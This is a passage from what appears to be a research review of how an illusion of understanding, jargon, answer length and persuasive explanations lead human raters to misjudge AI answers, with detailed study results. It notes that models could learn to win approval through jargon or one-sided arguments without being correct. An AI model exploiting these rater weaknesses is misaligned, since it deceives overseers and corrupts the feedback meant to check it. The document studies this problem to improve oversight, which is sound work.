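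Wilson also argues that the lasting fall refutes regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression can also produce a lasting fall. If a student gives a 7 partly by accident, the next rating will probably be lower, and it may well still be lower a week later. A better argument is that regression works in both directions. Accidental 1s should rise as accidental 7s fall, so the average of everyone's ratings should hardly move unless the experimenter has selected the high ones.

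Initial elevation bias is harder to dismiss, because it raises everyone's first ratings together. Wilson would have needed a group that explained nothing to measure how much the bias contributed to the change over the week, but didn't include one. Twenty-two of the students said they had looked up at least one of the devices between the sessions, and Wilson excluded their ratings for those devices. The other students, about five in six, reported no such lookup.

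### Lower self-ratings and unchanged opinions

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman applied the method to politics. They proposed that people can hold extreme views on complicated policies partly because they think they understand how the policies work. After people explained in detail how a policy works, they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Neither change occurred when people listed their reasons for favouring or opposing the policy. Explaining also reduced donations to political advocacy groups.

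In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio tried to replicate these findings in three preregistered studies. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate.

Sloman returned to the question with Vives in 2022, arguing that explaining a policy can moderate a position that depends on the policy's expected consequences, but not one based on a protected value, which is something a person refuses to trade away. For example, someone who supports a carbon tax because it will cut emissions might soften on finding that they can't explain how it would. Someone who opposes the death penalty because they believe killing is wrong has no such reason to reconsider. The distinction is sensible, but the failed replications still count against any general rule that people who discover their ignorance will change their minds.

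Raters may keep the same judgement after realising they understand less than they thought, because the judgement may never have depended on their sense of understanding. For example, a rater may prefer the long, wrong answer about salt mainly because it looks thorough. If they then try to explain the melting and fail, they may lower the rating of their own understanding from 5 to 3 but still prefer that answer, because it looks as thorough as before.

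Feeling that they understand less might even make raters worse at oversight. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues found that people who had tried to explain something revised their opinions towards the expert consensus, even when they had explained an unrelated topic. Deferring makes sense when a real expert is available, but a rater usually has only the model's two answers, and the one that sounds more expert may be the wrong one.

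## Why an explanation can satisfy a reader who has not understood it

Participants in the Yale experiments had to supply every step of an explanation themselves, but a rater reads an explanation that is already written. To catch a bad one, the rater has to notice that a step is missing or false while reading fluent sentences about the other steps. A rater may also know that they don't understand the subject and still think the explanation is good, much as people trust a surgeon without being able to operate.

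### Feeling that one has understood a text

Psychologists use the term "illusion of knowing" for a reader's belief that they have understood a text when they haven't. According to *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring*, it typically appears in judgements people make straight after learning something, while the material is still in working memory. Raters, too, normally give their verdicts straight after reading.

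A false explanation can produce this feeling as well as a true one. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, watched one of two videos about force. The videos were about equally long and equally easy to follow, but one taught common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object stores force until it runs out. Both groups felt equally sure that they had understood, though the group with the false video came away with more misconceptions and less correct knowledge. The researchers had expected the false video to leave people feeling surer, because the misconceptions fit everyday experience. If people feel the same after a true explanation and a false one, the feeling can't help them tell which is true.

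The same paper describes a video on a German YouTube channel that presents force as something a car "has". By June 2021 it had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. A like roughly resembles a preference label, although viewers may have liked the jokes or the presenter rather than the explanation.

Ease of reading probably contributes to the feeling of understanding. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* describes an earlier experiment in which students read a paragraph about the science of climate change. Those who also saw a photo of a flooded street reported understanding the science better, though the photo explained nothing. One interpretation is that the photo made related ideas come to mind more easily, and the students took that ease as a sign of understanding.

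### What jargon does to an empty explanation

Jargon usually makes a text harder to read, so readers should dislike it if their satisfaction depends only on ease. In earlier research, some psychologists had found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication had found that it makes them less comprehensible. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, suspected that the two groups were testing different things. The psychologists had mostly added jargon to poor explanations, while the science communication researchers had substituted it for plain words in fairly complete ones.

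In their Study 1A, 737 people each read three circular explanations, which merely restate the thing in question. One topic was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The plain version was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A longer version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third version replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron. None of the versions explains how crushing candy leads to light.

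Study 1B used the same topics with partial explanations, and Study 1C used complete ones. In the complete explanation of the candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges energy, and whatever absorbs this energy can give it off again as visible light. Readers rated each explanation from 1 to 7. The table shows their estimated average ratings for the plain wording and how jargon changed them.

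| Explanation | Rating | Plain wording | Added jargon | Jargon replacing plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular | Satisfying | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Partial | Satisfying | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | Satisfying | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Circular | Comprehensible | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | Comprehensible | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Comprehensible | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

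The three changes of a tenth of a point or less are too small to tell apart from zero. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It also made explanations harder to follow, except when it was added to a circular explanation, where it had no clear effect on comprehensibility. When jargon replaced the plain words of a circular explanation, readers found the explanation both harder to follow and more satisfying.

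Readers could still tell a good explanation from an empty one. Circular explanations with added jargon scored about 3.5 for satisfaction, while complete ones in plain words scored 4.4. Adding jargon closed a little over 40% of the gap between plain circular explanations and plain complete ones, though this comparison is rough because different people rated the two kinds. The results suggest that raters are most likely to be misled when neither answer contains a real explanation, since the one with more technical vocabulary may then win. That could happen often with questions that are too hard for the model.

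These participants resembled raters more than the Yale students did, because they were online workers paid 70 cents for about four minutes of judging other people's text. But they saw one explanation at a time, while a rater usually sees two. Raters might notice more easily that an answer is circular when they read it next to a complete one, but these experiments didn't test this.

### How an unfamiliar word fills a gap

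Cruz and Lombrozo think that even untrained readers notice that a plain circular explanation leaves something out, but that when an authoritative term appears where the missing step should be, readers assume it stands for that step. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" may not know what base excision repair is but still suppose that it connects the candles to the cancer.

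To test this, Cruz and Lombrozo asked 1,014 people in Study 2A how satisfying each explanation was and how many gaps it had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80 points, but it didn't change satisfaction with complete explanations. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the effect on satisfaction. That analysis can't show which came first, because each person gave both ratings on the same page, and someone who already likes an explanation may see fewer gaps in it. Later experiments in the series provide better evidence, because readers became less satisfied with jargon after a task that exposed the gaps.

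Jargon may make circular explanations more satisfying partly because it suggests that an expert wrote them. In Study 2A, jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones, and only the circular ones became more satisfying. But perceived expertise can't explain this pattern by itself, because jargon raised it for the complete explanations too.

The readers might also have learned something from the jargon. Someone who remembers that electrons are leptons could guess that electricity has something to do with the sparks. So in Study 2B, Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters of the technical terms into meaningless words. An explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases referred to "dryholysis and egenacidosis" instead of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. The 509 readers still found the circular explanations more satisfying with these words than without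 them. In Study 2C, the researchers put invented terms such as "bensatonicity" into mock social media posts, and stopped asking readers how much jargon they had noticed, in case the question drew their attention to it. The effect appeared again among the 1,012 readers in this study.

Invented words raised satisfaction less than real ones did. Adding up the parts of each analysis gives a rise of about 0.85 of a point for real jargon in Study 2A, 0.42 for the scrambled words and 0.29 for the social media posts. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in other ways. Some readers may have got a little information from the real terms, or the scrambled words may have looked odd. But a reader can't learn anything about food waste from "egenacidosis", and it still made the explanation more satisfying.

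A reader satisfied by the word "leptons" may think only that the explanation would make sense to someone who knows the word, so this isn't quite the illusion of explanatory depth. But the two can occur together. In a later experiment in the series, people who had read jargon also expected to write better explanations of their own.

A name alone can sometimes satisfy a reader. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) point out that a listener may still learn something from such a label, because people who name a tendency may have found a real cause behind it.

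But people also accept labels when they have been told there is no such cause. In a story used in an experiment by Hemmatian (2020), a psychiatrist asks why a patient has certain symptoms, and two colleagues reply that she has "favoniphobia", an invented disorder. People thought this was a better explanation if the name was in established use, even when the story had said that the symptoms occur together by accident. The label still led them to believe that the symptoms had a common cause.

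Professional training doesn't seem to remove the preference. Chan and Sloman found that mental health professionals, like laypeople, rate circular explanations more highly when the diagnostic label is well established. Inattention and lack of reflection didn't explain the preference. People also don't need to trust the group that uses the label. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found that US partisans thought a circular explanation was more informative if a political community used its label, even if that community was the other party. However, they found explanations more persuasive when the label came from their own side.

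### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

People may also feel that they know something because they know where to find it. In nine experiments published in 2015, the psychologist Fisher, with Goddu and Keil, found that searching online led people to count information from the internet as their own knowledge. Participants first answered explanatory questions, such as why Swiss cheese has holes. Those who had searched online for the answers then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than those who had not.

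Reading several good explanations might make anyone feel well informed, so Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain more highly. Pictures on the web pages didn't account for the difference. In a fourth experiment, people who didn't search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading became as confident as the searchers. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews made the explanations feel familiar when people read them.

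If that is right, raters could get the same false familiarity without a search engine. A rater who compares two answers to one question reads much of the material twice, and the first answer may act as a preview of the second. Nobody in these experiments judged pairs of answers, so this is a guess. The way information arrives may also matter. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi found that people became more confident in their own knowledge when answers were easier to retrieve. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, found that the effect of searching depends on the cues people encounter while searching.

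Fisher, Goddu and Keil measured only how well people thought they could explain things. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, also scored what people wrote. They had 166 people answer one question with the internet and another without it, and compared people's confidence in their answers with independent judges' marks on a similar scale. Before writing, people overrated their answers by 0.60 points when they could use the internet and by 0.25 points when they couldn't. After writing, they overrated them by 0.55 and 0.25 points respectively.

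These differences are small (d = 0.19 and 0.16), and an earlier study by Pieschl found a larger one (d = 0.55). The reported p-values of .031 and .035 match a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .06 and .07. The replication therefore adds only modest support for the earlier finding.

Memory tests give clearer evidence of a gap between confidence and knowledge. *Information without knowledge*, by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, reports five experiments in which people studied for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

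Searching the web would probably improve a rater's labels on average, but it could also make it harder to find the remaining mistakes by asking raters how sure they are. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, a 2008 experiment, people answered questions before and after searching the web. Among 905 responses from people who had an answer beforehand, the share of right answers rose from about 70% to 83%. But those who were still wrong had become more confident. Of the people with wrong answers, 55% were confident or very confident before the search, and 82% were afterwards.

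People may feel they understand something merely because somebody else does. Sloman and Rabb tested this in 2016 in four experiments with invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows and a weather system that rains helium. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* reports the results. In the first experiment, people rated their understanding of a discovery at 2.42 out of 7 if they read that scientists understood it, and at 1.79 if they read that scientists didn't. Neither group had received any explanation. In the second, the averages were 1.93 when scientists understood the discovery, 1.77 when they understood it but had to keep it secret, and 1.63 when they didn't understand it. So it seemed to matter whether the knowledge was available. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*,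 similarly found that the mere prospect of an explanation can make people feel they understand how an algorithm works.

The differences Sloman and Rabb found were small, and all the ratings were near the bottom of the scale. Their experiments also lacked a group that read nothing about what scientists knew, so the results could mean that expert knowledge raises people's ratings or that expert ignorance lowers them. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020) added such a condition in a study of Chinese students, *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*. Ratings averaged 2.88 when experts understood the phenomenon, 2.78 when the text didn't say whether they did, and 2.60 when they didn't. Only the fall from 2.78 to 2.60 was statistically significant. The students answered faster than the researchers had hoped, which suggests that some weren't paying much attention. But *The Contagious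 Sense of Understanding Effect*, which reports three further experiments with a neutral baseline and 1,080 people, calls the effect "really a contagious sense of incomprehension" in its subtitle.

If this correction is right, knowing that experts understand a subject may do little to inflate a rater's confidence. The concern would instead be with answers that truthfully admit that scientists don't know why something happens. Such an answer may make raters feel that they understand less, and they may then prefer one that makes up a cause. These experiments didn't include that choice, so the effect on labels is unknown.

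### When trusting an unfamiliar word is reasonable

People can have good reason to accept words they don't understand. A pharmacist may warn a customer that grapefruit blocks an enzyme called CYP3A4 and so raises the level of a drug in the blood. Most customers have never heard of the enzyme, but they are right to avoid grapefruit, and they can repeat the name to a doctor who knows what it means. As the psychologist Michael Smithson told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald (*Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge*, 2017), people mostly need to know which expert to turn to, not what the expert knows.

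Cruz and Lombrozo defend their participants by arguing that a reader can treat jargon as a placeholder for an understanding that other people have. The jargon may also indicate that a phenomenon has a known cause, or that it is more complicated than it looks. Even a circular explanation therefore gives the reader some idea of where to look next.

An invented example shows how a surface cue such as jargon can lose most of its value as evidence. Suppose that half of all answers to some chemistry question are sound, and that a certain term appears in 80% of the sound answers and 20% of the unsound ones. For a reader with no other information, an answer containing the term has an 80% chance of being sound. If writers then learn that the term pleases readers, it might come to appear in 95% of sound answers and 90% of unsound ones. The chance would fall to 51%, but a reader unaware of the change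 would trust the term as much as before. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that language models could learn to favour jargon in this way, though they didn't test any models.

Their results probably also depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, and the researchers expect more sceptical readers to respond differently. Raters who read model answers all day might become sceptical, at least in subjects where they have caught a model bluffing. In other subjects they face the problem Dubourg (2025) raises of how an ignorant person can tell who is knowledgeable.

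The pharmacist's customer relies on the pharmacist because examiners and employers have already checked what pharmacists know, but a rater is supposed to be part of the check on the model. If raters approve an answer because it sounds knowledgeable, they are deferring to the model they were hired to assess, and the developers learn only that the answer sounded right.

In Studies 1A to 1C, jargon also made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice before deciding whether an explanation was true. Deferring to experts in this way is sensible, but a rating interface can easily fail to record it. A rater who finds an answer that mentions leptons satisfying, but would like to ask a physicist about it, can record the satisfaction by choosing that answer. The data will include the wish to ask a physicist only if the interface lets raters pass the question on.

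Training models to write plainly wouldn't fully solve this. Cruz and Lombrozo cite work by Scharrer and colleagues in which plain explanations made readers more confident in their own understanding, while jargon made them more willing to defer to experts. A rater may be less impressed by a false explanation in simple words, but also less likely to think anyone else needs to check it.

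## Evidence from people who judge or use AI answers

Direct evidence that raters overrate their understanding would have to come from people who label AI answers. For example, they would choose between two answers about how ibuprofen lowers a fever, then rate how well they understood the subject. Next, they would explain it without seeing the answers, or look for a planted error, and researchers would compare their performance with their ratings. A control group would label the same answers and rate themselves twice without explaining anything, because ratings can fall a little when people simply repeat them.

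No published study appears to have tested feedback raters for the illusion of explanatory depth. In the closest experiment, students read AI-written explanations and then wrote their own, but they didn't judge any answers. In the next closest experiments, people decided whether AI answers were right. These show how many wrong answers people accept, but the participants didn't have to explain the subject. Experiments on people who used AI to solve problems, or who tried to learn how an AI system behaves, are further from a rater's work. Wu's experiment with swapped answers is hard to rank because the participants did a preference rater's job, but nobody measured how well they understood the answers or how well they thought they understood them.

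### Students who learned from a chatbot

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned detailed explanations that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT beforehand. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group read nothing. The students then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how good an explanation they could write, before writing one and rating it.

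The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the chatbot group. Ratings in that group fell 0.54 points more than among students who read the same texts on a screen, and 0.90 points more than among students who read nothing. Since the chatbot and screen groups saw identical explanations, the quality of the text can't explain the difference between them. Repeated rating can't easily explain it either, because everyone gave two ratings. But the 0.54 estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a full point.

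*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that the chatbot group's explanations were less accurate than those of the students who had only read the texts. Without this result, a large gap in self-ratings could just mean that the chatbot group judged their own work more harshly.

The chatbot group's explanations were also shorter, which suggests they may have tried less hard. A student who predicts a 6, writes two lazy sentences and gives them a 4 may have been right both times. Effort could affect the second rating more here than in the Yale experiments, because here it concerned a piece of writing, while both Yale ratings concerned what a person had known at the start.

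It is also unclear which group raters resemble. Raters who type prompts and wait for replies somewhat resemble the chatbot group, while those who receive finished answers are more like the students who read the texts on a screen. The reported figures imply that those students' ratings fell by only about 0.36 more than the ratings of students with nothing to read, a difference probably too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The experiment is therefore better evidence about chatting with an AI than about reading its answers. Even the effect of chatting is uncertain, because the chatbot group also knew that an AI had supplied the text.

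### How length affects confidence in an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that AI answers were correct. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level. Others judged answers from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions.

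The researchers also extracted each model's own probability for its answer, which the participants never saw. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the models' probabilities did.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own probability that its answer was correct, people better estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. The models' ordinary explanations had evidently left out useful information about the chance of error.

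The overestimation partly results from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to more reliable answers might sensibly start with a higher estimate. This objection doesn't apply to the effect of length, which the researchers measured by comparing explanations with each other.

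The length effect fits the account of the salt rater, who preferred four wrong paragraphs to two correct sentences. But people can be confident in an answer without feeling that they understand it. Steyvers and colleagues expected most participants to lack expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, so many may have trusted the model while knowing they couldn't explain the answer themselves.

### Hard science problems with wrong answers

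Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. One problem was a difficult integral that few participants could have solved, though they knew some of the underlying school mathematics.

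Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Half the problems were the same for everyone, and the other half varied at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had some reason to be careful.

The researchers randomly divided people into five conditions, with 25 people in each:

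- The answer alone.
- The answer with DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace, the long working-out it produces before answering.
- The answer with a summary of that trace.
- The answer with a short argument in its favour. Another model wrote this argument, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct whether it was or not.
- The answer with arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. According to the paper's introduction, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But in the first table of results, the answer-only group has the highest false trust, at 47.3%. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation.

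False trust is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many right answers people accept. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted all of them would have a false trust of 50%, as would someone who flipped a coin, on average. The answer-only group therefore did only slightly better than guessing. An explanation can lower false trust while leading people to accept a few more wrong answers, if it also leads them to accept many more right ones.

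For oversight, the false acceptance rate is more useful, because it is the share of wrong answers that people let through. It follows from two other figures in the paper. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all their judgements that were correct. Since half the answers were right and half were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected:

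$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false acceptance rate})}{2}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

For the answer-only group, this rate is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The paper also reports the rate directly, as "misjudgment". Those figures differ from the derived ones by about a percentage point in some conditions, apparently because the two sets of results include slightly different responses. The figures below are percentages.

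| What people saw | Recall | Accuracy | False acceptance rate, derived | False acceptance rate, reported | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of trace | 64.6 | 56.2 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for | 75.0 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 60.4 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

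People who saw a one-sided argument accepted 58% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer. Yet their false trust was lower, because they also accepted many more of the right answers.

Each false acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the answer-only group runs from 44% to 64%. The difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the four-point rise with a one-sided argument and the seven-point fall with arguments on both sides could easily be due to chance.

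The largest difference, 11 points, is between showing arguments on one side and showing them on both. This difference is also within the margin of error in a simple comparison of percentages, but it was statistically significant (p = .017) in a regression that Palod and colleagues used to account for differences between people and between problems. In the same regression, people judged more accurately with arguments on both sides than with the answer alone (p = .032). But the researchers made four such comparisons for each of these outcomes, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

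The paper's abstract calls reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", but the figures for traces don't really support this. People who saw a trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw nothing extra, and about 15 percentage points more of the right ones. That gain barely exceeds its margin of error, but it is at least as well supported as any harm from the traces.

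It is also unclear why arguments on both sides might help. In the paper's example, DeepSeek R1 had solved the integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying an actual one. A careful reader might take such a vague objection as a sign that the answer was right, while a less careful one might become more suspicious of everything. With both arguments, people in this sample accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, so general suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation.

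The participants also reported whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This was the experiment's closest measure of felt understanding, although it concerned the model's reasoning more than the chemistry or mathematics. Participants found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, and these arguments also had the highest false acceptance rate. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

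One would expect that pattern if feeling informed makes people less critical. But people reported how helpful an explanation was after judging the answer, so those who had just accepted the answer may have been reluctant to call its reasoning useless. The difference in accuracy for traces, 56% against 67%, is also small enough to be due to chance.

Before seeing an AI answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who claimed to know the answer had to give it and rate their confidence. Even then, 21% to 33% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong, depending on the condition. Some of them had probably overestimated what they knew, though few judgements came from people who claimed to know the answer. Comparing their own answers with their confidence would test this more directly, but the published results use the ratings mainly to sort people by familiarity.

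### Solving problems with an AI's help

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a larger preregistered experiment on people's confidence in work they had done with AI. Their 559 participants solved ten logic problems from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam, each with a chat window beside it. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI would get exactly half right. Participants rated their confidence after each problem and, at the end, estimated how many they had solved.

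| What the AI showed | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| Full reasoning trace, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 |
| Summary of reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 |

People in every group beat the AI's score of five, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. But they overestimated their scores by about two problems, and their estimates were barely related to their actual scores, with a correlation of 0.10 or less in each group. With only ten problems per person, the scores are noisy, which lowers the correlation somewhat.

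Confidence on individual problems was nearly as uninformative. On a scale from 0 to 100, people were only five to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The three groups averaged between 0.29 and 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by always saying they were 50% sure.

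People may have been overconfident here without overrating their understanding of logic. Most people would expect a modern AI to get more than half of such problems right, and someone who trusted it could reasonably expect a score of eight. The researchers had picked problems that made this expectation wrong. People's difficulty in telling their correct answers from their mistakes is better evidence of a problem for oversight, because it depends less on how often the AI is right.

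People who saw full traces scored lower than the others, but they also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and had to press a button to reveal the AI's final answer. Either difference might have contributed to their lower scores. The comparison between answers alone and summaries is cleaner because both came from GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the AI slightly more but didn't help them solve more problems. They also didn't significantly increase how much people overestimated their scores.

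PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which people often pasted questions into a chatbot and accepted its output with little checking. The researchers suggested the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible reason for the users' misplaced confidence. But a person who copies an answer without reading the explanation could be just as overconfident because they trust the chatbot. Asking people to solve a similar problem alone, or to explain why the answer is right, would help distinguish these explanations.

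### Thinking one understands the AI itself

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to explain what they had learned. This was an early study in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Participants imagined lending money on an online platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of failing to repay. A table showed the details of 16 loan requests, with red shading for details that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points.

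After exploring the table, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the model's predictions. A 4 meant they thought they understood which details mattered more than others. They then wrote an explanation of how the model behaved, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how they had done, rating their understanding again after each step. Forty people did the study with a moderator supervising by video call, and 107 online workers did it alone. Only the online workers also rated their understanding before seeing any shading.

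| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the shading | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The shading made the online workers feel that they understood the model better, but they averaged only 2.66 correct answers on the eight questions. The supervised participants averaged 2.85. Guessing would have produced about 1.9, so people had learned something, though less than their ratings suggested.

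Writing an explanation led people with a moderator to lower their ratings, but it made little difference to people working alone online. The online workers also spent less time on it, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9. Most of them lowered their ratings only when they saw their mistakes. Feedback raters also usually work alone online, so writing an explanation might not reveal much to them unless someone also tells them what they got wrong. The comparison isn't a fair test of the moderator's effect, because the participants with a moderator came from a university mailing list and may have differed from the online workers in other ways.

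The study had no group that rated its understanding repeatedly without explaining anything, but the online workers' ratings stayed almost level through two repetitions, so repetition alone probably didn't cause the large fall at the end. Disappointment may have contributed, since someone told they got three of eight questions right may lower their rating whether or not the test was fair. Some questions required participants to predict a risk to within a range of 20 percentage points, which is hard even for someone who knows roughly what the model is doing.

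Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found that people rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works lower after trying to explain it. This extends the illusion to a new kind of device, but it is little evidence of whether people can judge what ChatGPT writes, because raters need to understand the subject of an answer rather than the model that produced it. A rater can spot a false explanation of why salt melts ice without knowing how language models work.

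Many researchers in this field still measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visualisations of an AI system's decisions, with or without explanations written by a language model. Those who saw the explanations felt they understood the decisions better. They also trusted the system more, and the feeling of understanding statistically accounted for part of that increase. The extra trust may have been deserved, but Chromik and colleagues' results are a reason to test what people learned before assuming that it was.

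### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Each participant in Wu's swap experiment compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. Four of the trials included a swap, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. The page that asked for a justification showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again.

People could miss a swap in different ways, and Wu sorted the written justifications to find out what they had done.

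| Justification | Number out of 200 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

In 42 cases, people clearly defended the answer they had rejected, like the participant who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer. In another 69, they gave reasons that matched their original choice even though the page showed something else. They may have remembered what they liked and barely looked at the page. Vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", could have come from either group, or from someone in a hurry. AI models did most of the sorting, with some checking by hand, so these counts are less certain than the overall rate.

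The 42 defences of rejected answers show that the reasons people give can be unstable. If someone chose an answer because it explained the name "morning star", that reason shouldn't apply to an answer that doesn't explain the name. Yet people found new reasons, apparently without noticing. Developers who collect written reasons with preference labels therefore can't assume that those reasons produced the labels.

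But missing a swap doesn't show that someone has overrated their understanding. An astronomer who knows all about Venus could choose the right answer, skim the next page and miss the swap, failing Wu's test without having any illusion. A rater who wrongly believes they understand why salt melts ice might still pass the test, because they prefer the long answer so strongly that they notice at once when the short one replaces it.

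Some of the answers may also have been about equally good, so that a person could honestly find something to praise in either. The participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Raters whose tools keep both answers on the screen, as professional tools often do, might also catch more swaps than these participants did.

Raters can also label answers consistently while giving unstable reasons. A rater may prefer the longer answer every time but invent a different reason each time. Wu didn't ask participants to choose again after a swap, so the experiment doesn't show whether their preferences had changed. They might have, because in earlier research that Wu cites, experimenters secretly swapped people's choices between photographs of faces, and the swaps influenced which faces those people preferred later.

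## How overrated understanding biases preference labels

A simple numerical model can illustrate how raters who overrate their understanding could damage preference labels, and how badly. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not based on data.

### A rater who can check part of an answer

Take the two answers about salt and ice again. Answer A is short and correct, and answer B is long, technical and wrong. Suppose a rater can check a share $k$ of what matters in the comparison and fills in the rest from surface cues. The difference they perceive between the answers is then

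$$\text{perceived difference} = k \times \text{true difference} + (1-k) \times \text{cue difference}$$

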